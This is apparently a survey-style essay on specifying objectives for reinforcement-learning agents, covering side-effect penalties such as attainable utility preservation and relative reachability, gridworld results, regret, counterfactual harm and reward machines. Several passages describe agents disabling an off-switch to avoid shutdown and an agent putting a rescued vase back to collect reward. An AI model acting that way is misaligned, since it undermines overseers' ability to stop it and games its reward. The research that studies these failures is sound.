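In one known environment, a utility over trajectories can usually express all three penalties. Across environments, no single utility works for any of them, for the same reason as with the original house objective. An extended outcome would have to include the transition function and specify what "doing nothing" means. Skalse and Abate cite work on side effects as an example of objectives that are natural to state in modal terms.

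### Attainable utility preservation

Reaching a state is only one thing a designer might want to do later. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers the risk that the designer may have given the agent the wrong reward. The designer can correct the reward later, but this won't help if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs. The agent should therefore stay able to do well under the right reward, whatever that is.

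Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total of Rᵢ that the agent could get after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), with both sums over i.

For example, suppose the house has three auxiliary rewards, each paying 1 per step in a different room, and γ is 0.9. In environment 1, entering the closet lowers the attainable total for the hall from 10 to 1 and for the garden from 8.1 to 0, and raises the total for the closet from 8.1 to 9. These changes add up to 18, and dividing by the sum of the original totals, 26.2, gives a penalty of about 0.69λ. In environment 2 the penalty is about 0.10λ. Once the agent is inside the latched closet, pushing the door incurs no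 penalty because it has the same effect as standing still.

Turner and colleagues say that this reward defines a new Markov decision process. Given the transition function, which determines every Qᵢ, the reward depends only on the state and the action. They prove that an agent can learn the auxiliary values and the final reward together by Q-learning, a standard method that needs no model of the environment. The auxiliary rewards can be the same in every environment, so a designer who doesn't know about the latch can still write down the objective.

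Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. Penalizing gains discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown, even though nobody would object to an agent becoming better able to serve the right goal. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then disabling the off-switch increases what the agent can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which returns to AUP, similarly defends penalizing absolute changes as a way to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

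### Options as reward from later tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar objective from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. At each step, they suppose, there is a probability of 1 − γ that the current task ends and the agent gets a new one, which is to reach some goal state i. If F(i) is the probability of goal i, the agent receives an extra reward of

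β(1 − γ) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)],

where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the best policy takes to reach the goal from s. (The factor 1 − γ becomes 1 if s ends the episode.) This resembles the earlier example in which a call names a room and the agent has to go there, except that slower trips now earn less. With all three rooms equally likely, the average Vᵢ is 0.93 in the hall, 0.90 in the closet with the opening door and 0.33 in the latched closet.

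Since the second task is only simulated, the extra reward is still a modal reward, even though it has the form of a forecast.

This version also gives the agent a reason to take away the sushi, since some later tasks might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues say an extra reward creates an *interference incentive* if some policy does better than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed. In their simplest example, the world moves permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. When γ is 0.9, the agent does better by preventing the change unless later tasks are at least ten times as likely to need the second state as the first.

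Their solution is to add a reference agent, which follows the baseline policy from the start. When a later task begins, both agents set off for the goal, and the reward comes only when both have arrived:

Vᵢ(s, z) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(z))].

If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent can't complete tasks that require it, so saving it earns no reward. In a deterministic environment, no policy can do better than the baseline policy, because no agent can complete a later task before the reference agent does.

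This is also relative reachability in another form. In a deterministic environment, Vᵢ(s, z) is the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(z), which equals

Vᵢ(z) − max(Vᵢ(z) − Vᵢ(s), 0).

The first term depends only on the reference agent, which the actual agent can't influence, and the second is the loss in discounted reachability. So when all goals are equally likely, the extra reward is a fixed amount minus relative reachability. In the house, average discounted reachability falls from 0.93 to 0.87 in the closet that opens and to 0.30 in the latched one, giving discounted penalties of 0.06 and 0.63.

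The equivalence depends on running the baseline from the start. With the stepwise baseline, once an agent is in the latched closet, its baseline state is also the closet. Its relative reachability penalty is 0 from then on, but its average reward from later tasks stays at 0.33 instead of returning to 0.93.

### What goes wrong in the gridworlds

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in small grid environments. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, averaged the results over 20 runs, and scored them from 0 (undesired behavior) to 1 (desired behavior). They used this hidden score to choose each penalty's weight. A designer wouldn't normally have that score, so the results show roughly how well each penalty can do with good tuning.

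In the first test, a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because the agent took the sushi off the belt. With either inaction baseline, both scored close to 1. The starting-state baseline therefore caused the failure, since the same measures worked once the baseline allowed for the person eating.

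In the second test, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With inaction from the start as the baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back to be destroyed. The vase is broken in the baseline run, so while it is intact, the agent is further from all the states with a broken vase and keeps being penalized for this. Switching to the stepwise baseline fixed the problem. Undiscounted relative reachability fixed it without a change of baseline, because an agent that can still break the vase has lost no options. The failure therefore occurs only with both a baseline in which the vase breaks and a measure that counts reversible changes.

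In the third test, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner is quicker but leaves it stuck there. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines because pushing the box either way makes the old state unreachable. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well with all three baselines, so the failure comes from the unreachability measure rather than the baseline.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2019, with 30 random auxiliary rewards:

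| Agent | Leaves the crate movable | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP (stepwise baseline, gains and losses) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP with inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
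| AUP with losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability (inaction from the start, losses only) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Relative reachability fails two of the five tests, but AUP also fails each of them when it adopts one of relative reachability's design choices. The agent puts the vase back because of the baseline, and it disables the off-switch because the penalty ignores gains. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute changes. In the crate test, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the damage, which suggests that breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve at once.

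The two groups got different results for the off-switch when the baseline was the starting state. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with this baseline, while Turner and colleagues' agent did so only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. The difference may come from tuning, since Turner and colleagues kept λ at 0.67 and Krakovna and colleagues tried weights of up to 300.

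In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight that still let the agent finish its task, which a designer could do in practice. The future-task agent took the sushi in every episode without a reference agent and never took it with one. With the reference agent, it also caused no side effects in the vase and box tests or in a puzzle with two boxes. Whenever the task required an irreversible step, an agent whose only extra reward was for being able to return to the start did no better than one with no extra reward. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the values could handle that puzzle, but caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

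### A larger test

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced more difficult environments and said that both measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, the output of a network that compresses what the agent sees into one number. They measured side effects by how far patterns of green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

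In the task where new cells appear at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward that the same learning algorithm earned without a penalty, and caused 39% of the side effects. In three static tasks, it caused between 28% and about 75% of the unpenalized agent's side effects, and in one of them it also earned less reward. An agent with a simpler penalty on any change from the starting state usually caused fewer side effects in the static tasks, but it usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random.

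Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments, and couldn't explain why using more than two auxiliary rewards worked poorly. The penalty also used learned estimates of Qᵢ, so the agents were maximizing an approximation of AUP.

### When should an agent undo its own effects?

The stepwise baseline stops the agent from putting the vase back on the belt, but also from cleaning up after itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to leave the house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

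The stepwise penalty for opening the door already includes the broken vase if the designer simulates what happens when the agent then does nothing. (Without this simulation, the agent would not be penalized for dropping a vase from a tall building, because by the time the vase lands, its breaking is the default.) Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and no benefit from closing it. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

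The same baseline led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Saving the vase was the point of that task, whereas opening the door was only a way to get to the store. Neither the transition function nor the baseline captures this difference. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to capture it, by rewarding every state in which the vase is safe instead of the act of taking it off the belt.

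Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no finished state to reward, and that a reward large enough to prevent undoing might also make the agent ignore side effects. The reward would also give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since the agent would keep earning it after the task is done. They propose using a causal graph to identify which later events are consequences of reaching the goal, so that the agent may undo everything else. This seems right for tasks with a clear goal, but somebody has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues don't settle how to handle other tasks.

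### Is doing nothing a good standard?

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) also adopts the stepwise baseline, partly because it gives an agent that does nothing a penalty of zero. This is a bad property for some agents, such as one driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline would not penalize this agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

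Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it should only represent what happens by default, because its purpose is to filter out bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes side-effect baselines as reference points for measuring impact, not for judging performance.

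I think the second view is right about what the baseline is for, but it doesn't help the driver. If the default would wreck the car at any moment, almost all smaller damage goes unpenalized, so the designer needs a different default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this too, but say such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

A better baseline also wouldn't make the measure account for the options' value. Relative reachability gives the same weight to losing access to a state with a clean river as to one with a polluted river. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting the states, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, and AUP can use auxiliary rewards that reflect what the designer cares about. But as Lindner and colleagues note, the designer then has to specify values over the whole environment, which a general penalty was supposed to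 make unnecessary.

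## Can regret and harm be written over actual trajectories?

Like side-effect penalties, regret and harm compare what happened with something that didn't. In reinforcement learning, a policy's regret is usually the gap between the best return that any policy could get in an environment and the return that this policy gets:

regret(π, τ) = max J(π′) − J(π), with the maximum over all policies π′.

In the house with the latching door, the best return is 0, so entering the closet and staying there has a regret of 9. If the door opens, the best return is 9, so the same policy has a regret of 0.

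In any one environment, the first term is a constant that doesn't depend on π, so minimizing regret ranks policies exactly as maximizing return does. The same holds under a prior over environments, because the average of the best returns is also a constant. If the return comes from a Markov reward, that reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, even though the size of the regret depends on what the agent could have achieved. The house return comes from a modal reward, so minimizing regret there is no easier to translate than the original objective.

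### An option that nobody chooses

A designer without a prior might instead use minimax regret, choosing the policy whose largest regret across environments is smallest. Suppose an agent must deliver a parcel on roads that may be icy or dry. It can take route a or route b, and later someone opens route c.

| Route | Return if icy | Return if dry | Regrets with a and b available | Regrets with a, b and c available |
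|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 6 and 0 | 9 and 0 |
| b | 6 | 3 | 0 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
| c | 9 | 0 | Not available | 0 and 10 |

With only routes a and b open, the largest regrets are 6 for a and 7 for b, so the designer picks a. Opening route c changes the largest regrets to 9 for a, 7 for b and 10 for c, so the designer switches to b, even though the agent never takes c.

Route c raises the best return on icy roads from 6 to 9, which adds 3 to the icy-road regret of both a and b. But a's largest regret is on icy roads and b's is on dry ones, so only a's largest regret goes up. Average regret would not have this problem. If icy and dry roads are equally likely, opening c raises the expected regret of a from 3 to 4.5 and that of b from 3.5 to 5, so a still has the lower expected regret.

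Economists say minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable option. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that no preference relation can represent regret minimization. It instead uses a choice function, which specifies what the agent would choose from each menu.

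No utility over trajectories can produce both of the designer's choices, since it would give a and b the same scores whether or not c was open. Adding the menu to the outcome prevents the reversal but still doesn't make minimax regret an expected utility. With only a and b open, an agent that takes a with probability 7/13 and b otherwise has an expected regret of about 3.2 on either kind of road. Minimax regret therefore ranks this mixture above both a and b, which no expected utility can do. (If the agent may randomize when all three routes are open, it does use c, about 47% of the time, and never takes b.)

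A defender of minimax regret can say that c is relevant because it shows how much the designer could lose by choosing a on icy roads. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker axiom, under which a new option can change the choice among the old ones only if it is strictly better than all of them in some state, as c is on icy roads. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives axioms for menu-dependent regret and notes that Anscombe and Aumann derived expected utility from menu-independent versions of several of them. So the disagreement is largely about whether preferences should depend on the menu.

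The agent may also never learn how large its regret was. If it enters the closet and doesn't try the door, its regret is 9 or 0, and nothing that happens to it reveals which. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* extends the rule to cases like this, where the decision maker may see only the outcome and know only that the actual state is one that could have produced it.

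### Caring about the forgone alternative

Regret can also be a feeling that people try to avoid. In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, proposed theories of choice based on it. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* suggests that expected utility theory appears to fail because money alone does not adequately describe an outcome. Someone who wins $100 may feel worse after learning that the other bet would have paid $200.

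In a common version of regret theory, a person compares two gambles state by state and prefers A to B if

Σ p(s) · Q(A(s) − B(s)) > 0, summed over states s,

where A(s) and B(s) are the utilities of the prizes. Q(−d) equals −Q(d), and large differences count more than in proportion. If Q(d) is just d, this is ordinary expected utility. Now take three equally likely states, and let Q square each difference while keeping its sign:

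| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Comparing A with B gives (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, so the person prefers A to B. The same calculation shows that she prefers B to C and C to A. No numerical score can produce this cycle. Any utility over prizes would make her indifferent, because each gamble gives her the same chances of 1, 2 and 3.

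Critics reply that such a person is easy to exploit. She would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with her original gamble and less money. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, generalize the theory to larger menus and show that nobody can then trap her in an endless cycle or bankrupt her this way. In the example, if she compares each gamble with the best prize she could have had from all three, each one falls short by 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so she has no reason to swap.

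Another defense is to redescribe the outcomes. If "A, having given up B" and "A, having given up C" are different outcomes, her choices don't form a cycle. But redescribing outcomes this way would remove any cycle, so transitivity alone no longer rules anything out. The theory can still make predictions if Q has to stay the same across choices. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms also require preferences that no choice can reveal. She can choose between "A, having given up B" and "B, having given up A", but no one can offer her a choice between "A, having given up B" and "A, having given up C".

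*Counterfactual desirability* (2015) extends the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to outcomes that include facts about what would have happened. It shows that people who care about such facts can still maximize a measure of desirability. This covers the Allais paradox, in which many people refuse an extra 1% risk of winning nothing when the alternative is a sure prize, but accept it when they would probably win nothing anyway. It also finds that the extra conditions needed to recover standard expected utility imply "highly implausible epistemic principles".

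### When does a treatment harm a patient?

Harm compares what happened to someone with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of action a in context x with outcome y, compared with a default action ā, as

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over y*.

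Here M is a model of how actions cause outcomes, Y_ā is the outcome the default would have produced, and U is the utility of the person affected. Benefit is defined the same way, with the difference reversed.

In their example, half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, who are allergic to it. With no treatment as the default and a utility of 1 for recovery:

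| Action | Patients who recover | Patients it saves | Patients it kills who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

An agent that maximizes expected recovery is indifferent between the two treatments, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favor treatment 1. Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An expected-utility maximizer therefore accepts any extra harm that brings an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues change this by subtracting λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ is its weight. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

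The cutoff at zero is essential to this definition. Without it, harm would be the utility under the default minus the actual utility. The average utility under the default is a constant, so minimizing expected harm would be the same as maximizing expected utility, as with expected regret.

If we know the causal model, an ordinary utility over actual outcomes can include the penalty. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so those deaths need no penalty. Someone who dies after treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of recovering without treatment, so each of those deaths gets a penalty of 0.5λ. Since 20% of patients die, the average penalty per patient is 0.1λ, as required.

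### Why the transition function isn't enough

Now suppose the recovery rate is one half with a drug and one half without it. The drug may change nobody's outcome, or it may reverse everyone's, saving the patients who would have died and killing those who would have lived. The transition function is the same in both cases, since recovery has a probability of one half whatever the doctor does. But the drug harms nobody in the first case and half of all patients in the second.

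For the house objective, we could repair the utility by adding the transition function to the outcome. Here we need a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable that determines its value from its causes and a noise term. Let e be 1 for a patient who would recover untreated and 0 for one who wouldn't. A treated patient's outcome is e if the drug does nothing and 1 − e if the drug reverses every patient's outcome. Since e is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both equations give the same probabilities.

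Richens and colleagues use cases like this to prove a theorem about "factual" objectives, which are to maximize the expected value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, context and actual outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They assume that utility depends enough on outcomes that no action is better than another regardless of their outcomes. They then prove that for any J, the relation between actions and outcomes can change in a way that makes some policy that maximizes J strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards.

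An example with two drugs shows the idea of the proof. In one world, drug A changes nobody's outcome and drug B reverses everyone's. In the other, the drugs swap roles. Every recovery rate is one half in both worlds, so J gives each drug the same expected score in both. A drug that maximizes J in one world therefore also maximizes it in the other, and it is the harmful drug in one of them.

The proof considers agents that choose between two options other than the default. Without that restriction, the theorem has an exception, since an objective that rewards only the default action is never strictly harmful. The default causes no harm by definition, so no other action can cause less. But an agent with this objective would never treat anyone, and the exception doesn't help a doctor choosing between two drugs.

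The modeler could avoid needing the causal model by adding e to the state, as we did with the latch. The transition function would then specify what each drug does to each type of patient, and a modal reward could penalize harm. But while an agent can discover the latch by trying the door, no one can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time. A trial of any size that records only treatment and recovery gives the same results in both worlds.

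A Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can still average over the two worlds to get a utility over histories, as it did for the two houses. But its beliefs about which world it is in never change, so if it starts at 50/50, it will always expect the drug to harm a quarter of its patients.

### How much can the data settle?

In the treatment example, the 10% figure for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have lived and those who would have died. If only patients who would have died anyway had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If only patients who would have lived had it, the treatment would harm 20%. The recovery rates are the same in all three cases.

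When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalizing the greatest harm consistent with the data. If every patient either recovers or dies, the share harmed by a treatment is at most the smaller of two shares: those who recover untreated and those who die when treated. This bound depends only on the transition function, so the penalty is a modal reward. But the bound is 20% for both treatments, so the penalty can't favor treatment 1.

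*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows which objectives avoid this problem. It considers losses that depend on all of a patient's potential outcomes, the outcomes that would follow each possible decision. Under a standard assumption about how patients are assigned treatments, the expected loss can be identified from data if and only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. Harm can't be written as such a sum because it counts patients who would both live if untreated and die if treated.

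Such sums can express more than a standard loss, which depends only on the decision and its actual outcome. Suppose a doctor requires a higher recovery rate from treatment 2 the better patients do untreated, but doesn't do this for treatment 1. Her choice between the treatments then depends on the recovery rate without treatment, which doesn't affect how a standard loss ranks them. When there are only two decisions, some standard loss always leads to the same choices. In either case, the expected loss depends only on the decision and the transition function, so it is a modal objective.

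In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), Koch, Imai and Strzalecki extend the von Neumann-Morgenstern framework to lotteries over complete lists of potential outcomes. Utilities that penalize harm or regret satisfy the axioms on this larger space, and reducing them to utilities over actual outcomes requires an additional axiom. Harm measured against a fixed default avoids the preference cycles of regret theory, because the comparison stays the same whatever other options are available.

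Sometimes we can work out from the trajectory what would have happened otherwise. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies by 20. One that penalizes variance never makes the clever trade, however strong the penalty, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. One that penalizes harm with weight λ makes the trade when λ is above about 12. If the assistant multiplies by 20 and Alice loses $2,000, she would have lost $100 without the assistant, so anyone who knows what it did can calculate the harm from the actual result.

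With drugs, a patient's outcome is observed only at the dose taken, so the model has to supply the outcome at any other dose. Using a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, they find that a harm penalty with λ = 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They also report that a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. But their calculation assumes that part of each patient's random variation would have been the same at any dose, so it cancels out when doses are compared. If that part were independent at each dose, the same data would imply more harm.

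### Objections to the counterfactual definition

One objection is that penalizing harm can lead to more deaths. With λ = 1, treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the doctor would rather use a harmless treatment that only 75% of patients survive, and five more patients in every hundred would die. A patient who doesn't know whether she has the allergy would have every reason to want treatment 2. The preference for treatment 1 over treatment 2 is easier to defend, since it doesn't lower the recovery rate. More generally, a blogger discussing Koch and colleagues' paper doesn't see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals and has never thought that regret makes sense as a concept in decision theory.

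Other objections concern which outcome to compare against. If Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that the default here is for Alice to keep the clubs. If she were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. This gives sensible answers, but someone has to choose the default, and in this example the choice depends on what Alice owes Bob.

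Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so under the basic definition Alice didn't harm him. The paper handles this case by measuring harm along particular causal paths. Eve doesn't actually steal the clubs. If that fact is held fixed, Bob would have kept them had Alice not taken them, so her theft harmed him.

This solution creates a further difficulty. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice can't stop Eve, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death. The two cases have the same causal model with different labels, yet many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore exclude Alice's effect on Eve in the first case and include it in the second. They argue that these are different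 questions about harm, each with a clear answer. But if so, a causal model, a utility and a default aren't enough to determine how much harm there was, and the outcome description must also specify which causal paths count.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below the default utility when another action could have led to a better one. Richens and colleagues object that this definition attributes harm to people who could not have helped. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The definition lets us hold fixed that the second sharpshooter doesn't fire, so it counts the officer's inaction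 as harm.

The two definitions also differ on treatment 1. In Richens and colleagues' model, 16% of patients die after treatment 1 but would have lived with treatment 2. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms none of them. A quantitative version of the rival definition compares each patient's outcome with the best available alternative, so it counts these deaths as harm.

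## Do the translations stay simple to state and possible to learn?

Even if a translation exists, a designer may be unable to use it because it is too long to write down or too hard to learn from. "Always be able to get back to the hall" is one short rule that applies in every house. In a known environment, an ordinary reward can replace this rule, but the reward is a table with one number for each state and action, and a house with different doors needs a different table.

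### How long is the table?

One way to measure a table's simplicity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. We can always write such a program from the rule, the transition function and a few lines that apply the rule to that function. The shortest program is therefore at most as long as these three parts combined.

The table's description may be much shorter. In environment 1, "−1 for each step in the closet" describes the whole table. In a large building where every door opens from both sides, the penalty for being locked in is zero everywhere, which is simpler to state than the rule.

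The table gets long when the environment is irregular. Suppose 1,000 closets open off the hall, and the builder tossed a coin for each one to decide whether to fit a latch. Recording the results in the table will almost certainly take about 1,000 bits in any encoding. If instead exactly 10 closets have latches, listing them takes about 78 bits, while the rule is the same length in both buildings.

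This comparison slightly overstates the table's disadvantage, since following the rule also requires finding out which closets latch. The designer has to find this out before training starts when using a table, but can leave it to the agent when using a rule.

### Using a table in the wrong house

A table also stops working when the agent moves. The replacement reward is −1 per step in the closet for environment 1 and +1 for environment 2. If we swap them, the original objective scores the resulting behavior as follows:

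| Reward the agent maximizes | House it is in | What it does | Score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step in the closet | Environment 2 (door opens) | Stays out of the closet | 0 | 9 |
| +1 per step in the closet | Environment 1 (door latches) | Enters and stays | −9 | 0 |

Without a correction, both agents lose 9. The designer can help the agent that stayed out, but not the one behind the latch. If she notices the mistake after 10 steps and installs the right reward, the agent that stayed out enters the closet and earns about 3.1, so it loses only about 5.9.

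Rewards for other purposes can have the same problem. In a tree-shaped environment, each state has only one possible history, so a Markov reward can express the preferences of an agent with diminishing returns. But Skalse and Abate point out that designing this reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would lead to different behavior in other environments.

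### Reaching a goal with discounted rewards

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities needs a translation that works whatever they are. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) require that, for any transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the original one. This is weaker than robust equivalence because it allows a translation to change the ranking of suboptimal policies.

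The house objective fails even this test, because the best policy depends on the door and no single utility over trajectories can make a different policy optimal in each house.

Some objectives about actual runs also can't be translated if the translation has to be a discounted reward. Alur and colleagues consider *reward machines*, in which the reward for each step depends on a finite memory of what has happened as well as on the step itself. For example, a reward machine can reward an agent only the first time it enters the garden. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine preserves optimality for the reach-the-goal objective under all transition probabilities.

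Discounting penalizes delay, but the reach-the-goal objective doesn't. Suppose an agent can get to the garden by a shortcut or through a porch. The shortcut works immediately with probability 0.99; otherwise the agent falls into a pit and never gets out. Each try at the porch door has a 1 in 100 chance of opening it, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually, and the porch is the better route under the reach-the-goal objective. But if the agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.99 and the porch only about 0.08.

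In general, if the porch door opens with probability q on each try, the porch is worth

γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

Raising the discount factor γ to 0.9999 makes the porch worth 0.9901, just enough to beat the shortcut. But if the door opens on only 1 try in 1,000, the porch is worth 0.91 and the agent takes the shortcut again. For any fixed γ below 1, a door that opens rarely enough causes the same mistake.

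The proof shows that designing the reward more carefully wouldn't help. If the shortcut always works and the porch door never opens, the reward must favor the shortcut by some margin. If the shortcut instead fails with a tiny probability and the porch door opens with a tiny probability, the porch becomes the better route. But nearly all of the discounted reward comes from the early steps, which will almost certainly be the same as before, so the reward still favors the shortcut. The proof doesn't use the limit on the machine's memory, so it also covers bounded discounted rewards that depend on the whole history. A similar proof works for safety objectives, such as "never fall into the pit".

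An option-based objective may be impossible to turn into a discounted reward without knowing the transition probabilities, but that alone doesn't distinguish it from ordinary goals, which a utility over trajectories can express.

Long-run average rewards avoid the problem with delay. If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 for every step after the agent first reaches the garden, the expected average is 0.99 for the shortcut and 1 for the porch. Alur and colleagues show that this works in general for objectives of reaching a goal. For safety objectives, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until something unsafe happens.

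"Return to the hall infinitely often" is harder to translate. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in the hall. An agent that returns once every 1,000 steps always meets the requirement but averages only 0.001. An agent with a 99% chance of staying in the hall forever and a 1% chance of getting trapped elsewhere averages 0.99, even though it may fail. Alur and colleagues prove that no finite machine works in every environment if its only input is labels such as "hall" or "not hall". During a long absence, a finite machine has to start repeating its internal states, so the average reward for an agent that rarely returns can be almost the same as for one that never does. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better.

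### Changing the environment as well

A translation can also change the environment in which the agent learns. Alur and colleagues call this a *sampling-based reduction* if we can simulate the new environment by running the old one, without knowing its transition probabilities. Each new state s̄ contains an old state s. When the agent takes an action ā, the simulator either moves to a new state without touching the old environment or picks an old action a, runs the old environment for one step and adds some bookkeeping. The probability of moving from s̄ to s̄′ is

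q₁(s̄, ā, s̄′) + the average over a of q₂(s̄, ā, a, s̄′) · τ(s′ | s, a)

where q₁ describes the moves that leave the old environment alone, q₂ describes the bookkeeping, and neither depends on τ. The reduction also includes a rule that turns policies for the new environment into policies for the old one.

For example, attaching a reward machine's internal state to the environment's state turns the machine's reward into a Markov reward. Another reduction handles discount factors that vary between rooms. Suppose γ should be 0.9 in the hall and 0.6 in the closet. We can use 0.9 everywhere and end the run with probability 1/3 at each closet step, which makes the effective discount there 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. We then raise the reward for each completed closet step by half to offset the runs that end before completing it.

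In 2019, Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues used this kind of reduction for objectives such as returning infinitely often. In effect, each visit to the hall ends the run in success with probability 1 − λ, so an agent that keeps returning is certain to succeed. If λ is 0.5, an agent that visits the hall three times and then gets trapped succeeds with probability 0.875. The reduction then wrongly ranks this agent above one with an 80% chance of returning forever and a 20% chance of never reaching the hall. Setting λ to 0.99 lowers the trapped agent's chance to about 0.03, but if it can visit the hall 1,000 times before getting trapped, its chance rises above 0.9999. For every environment, some λ is high enough, but how high depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues report that people use a large default value in practice.

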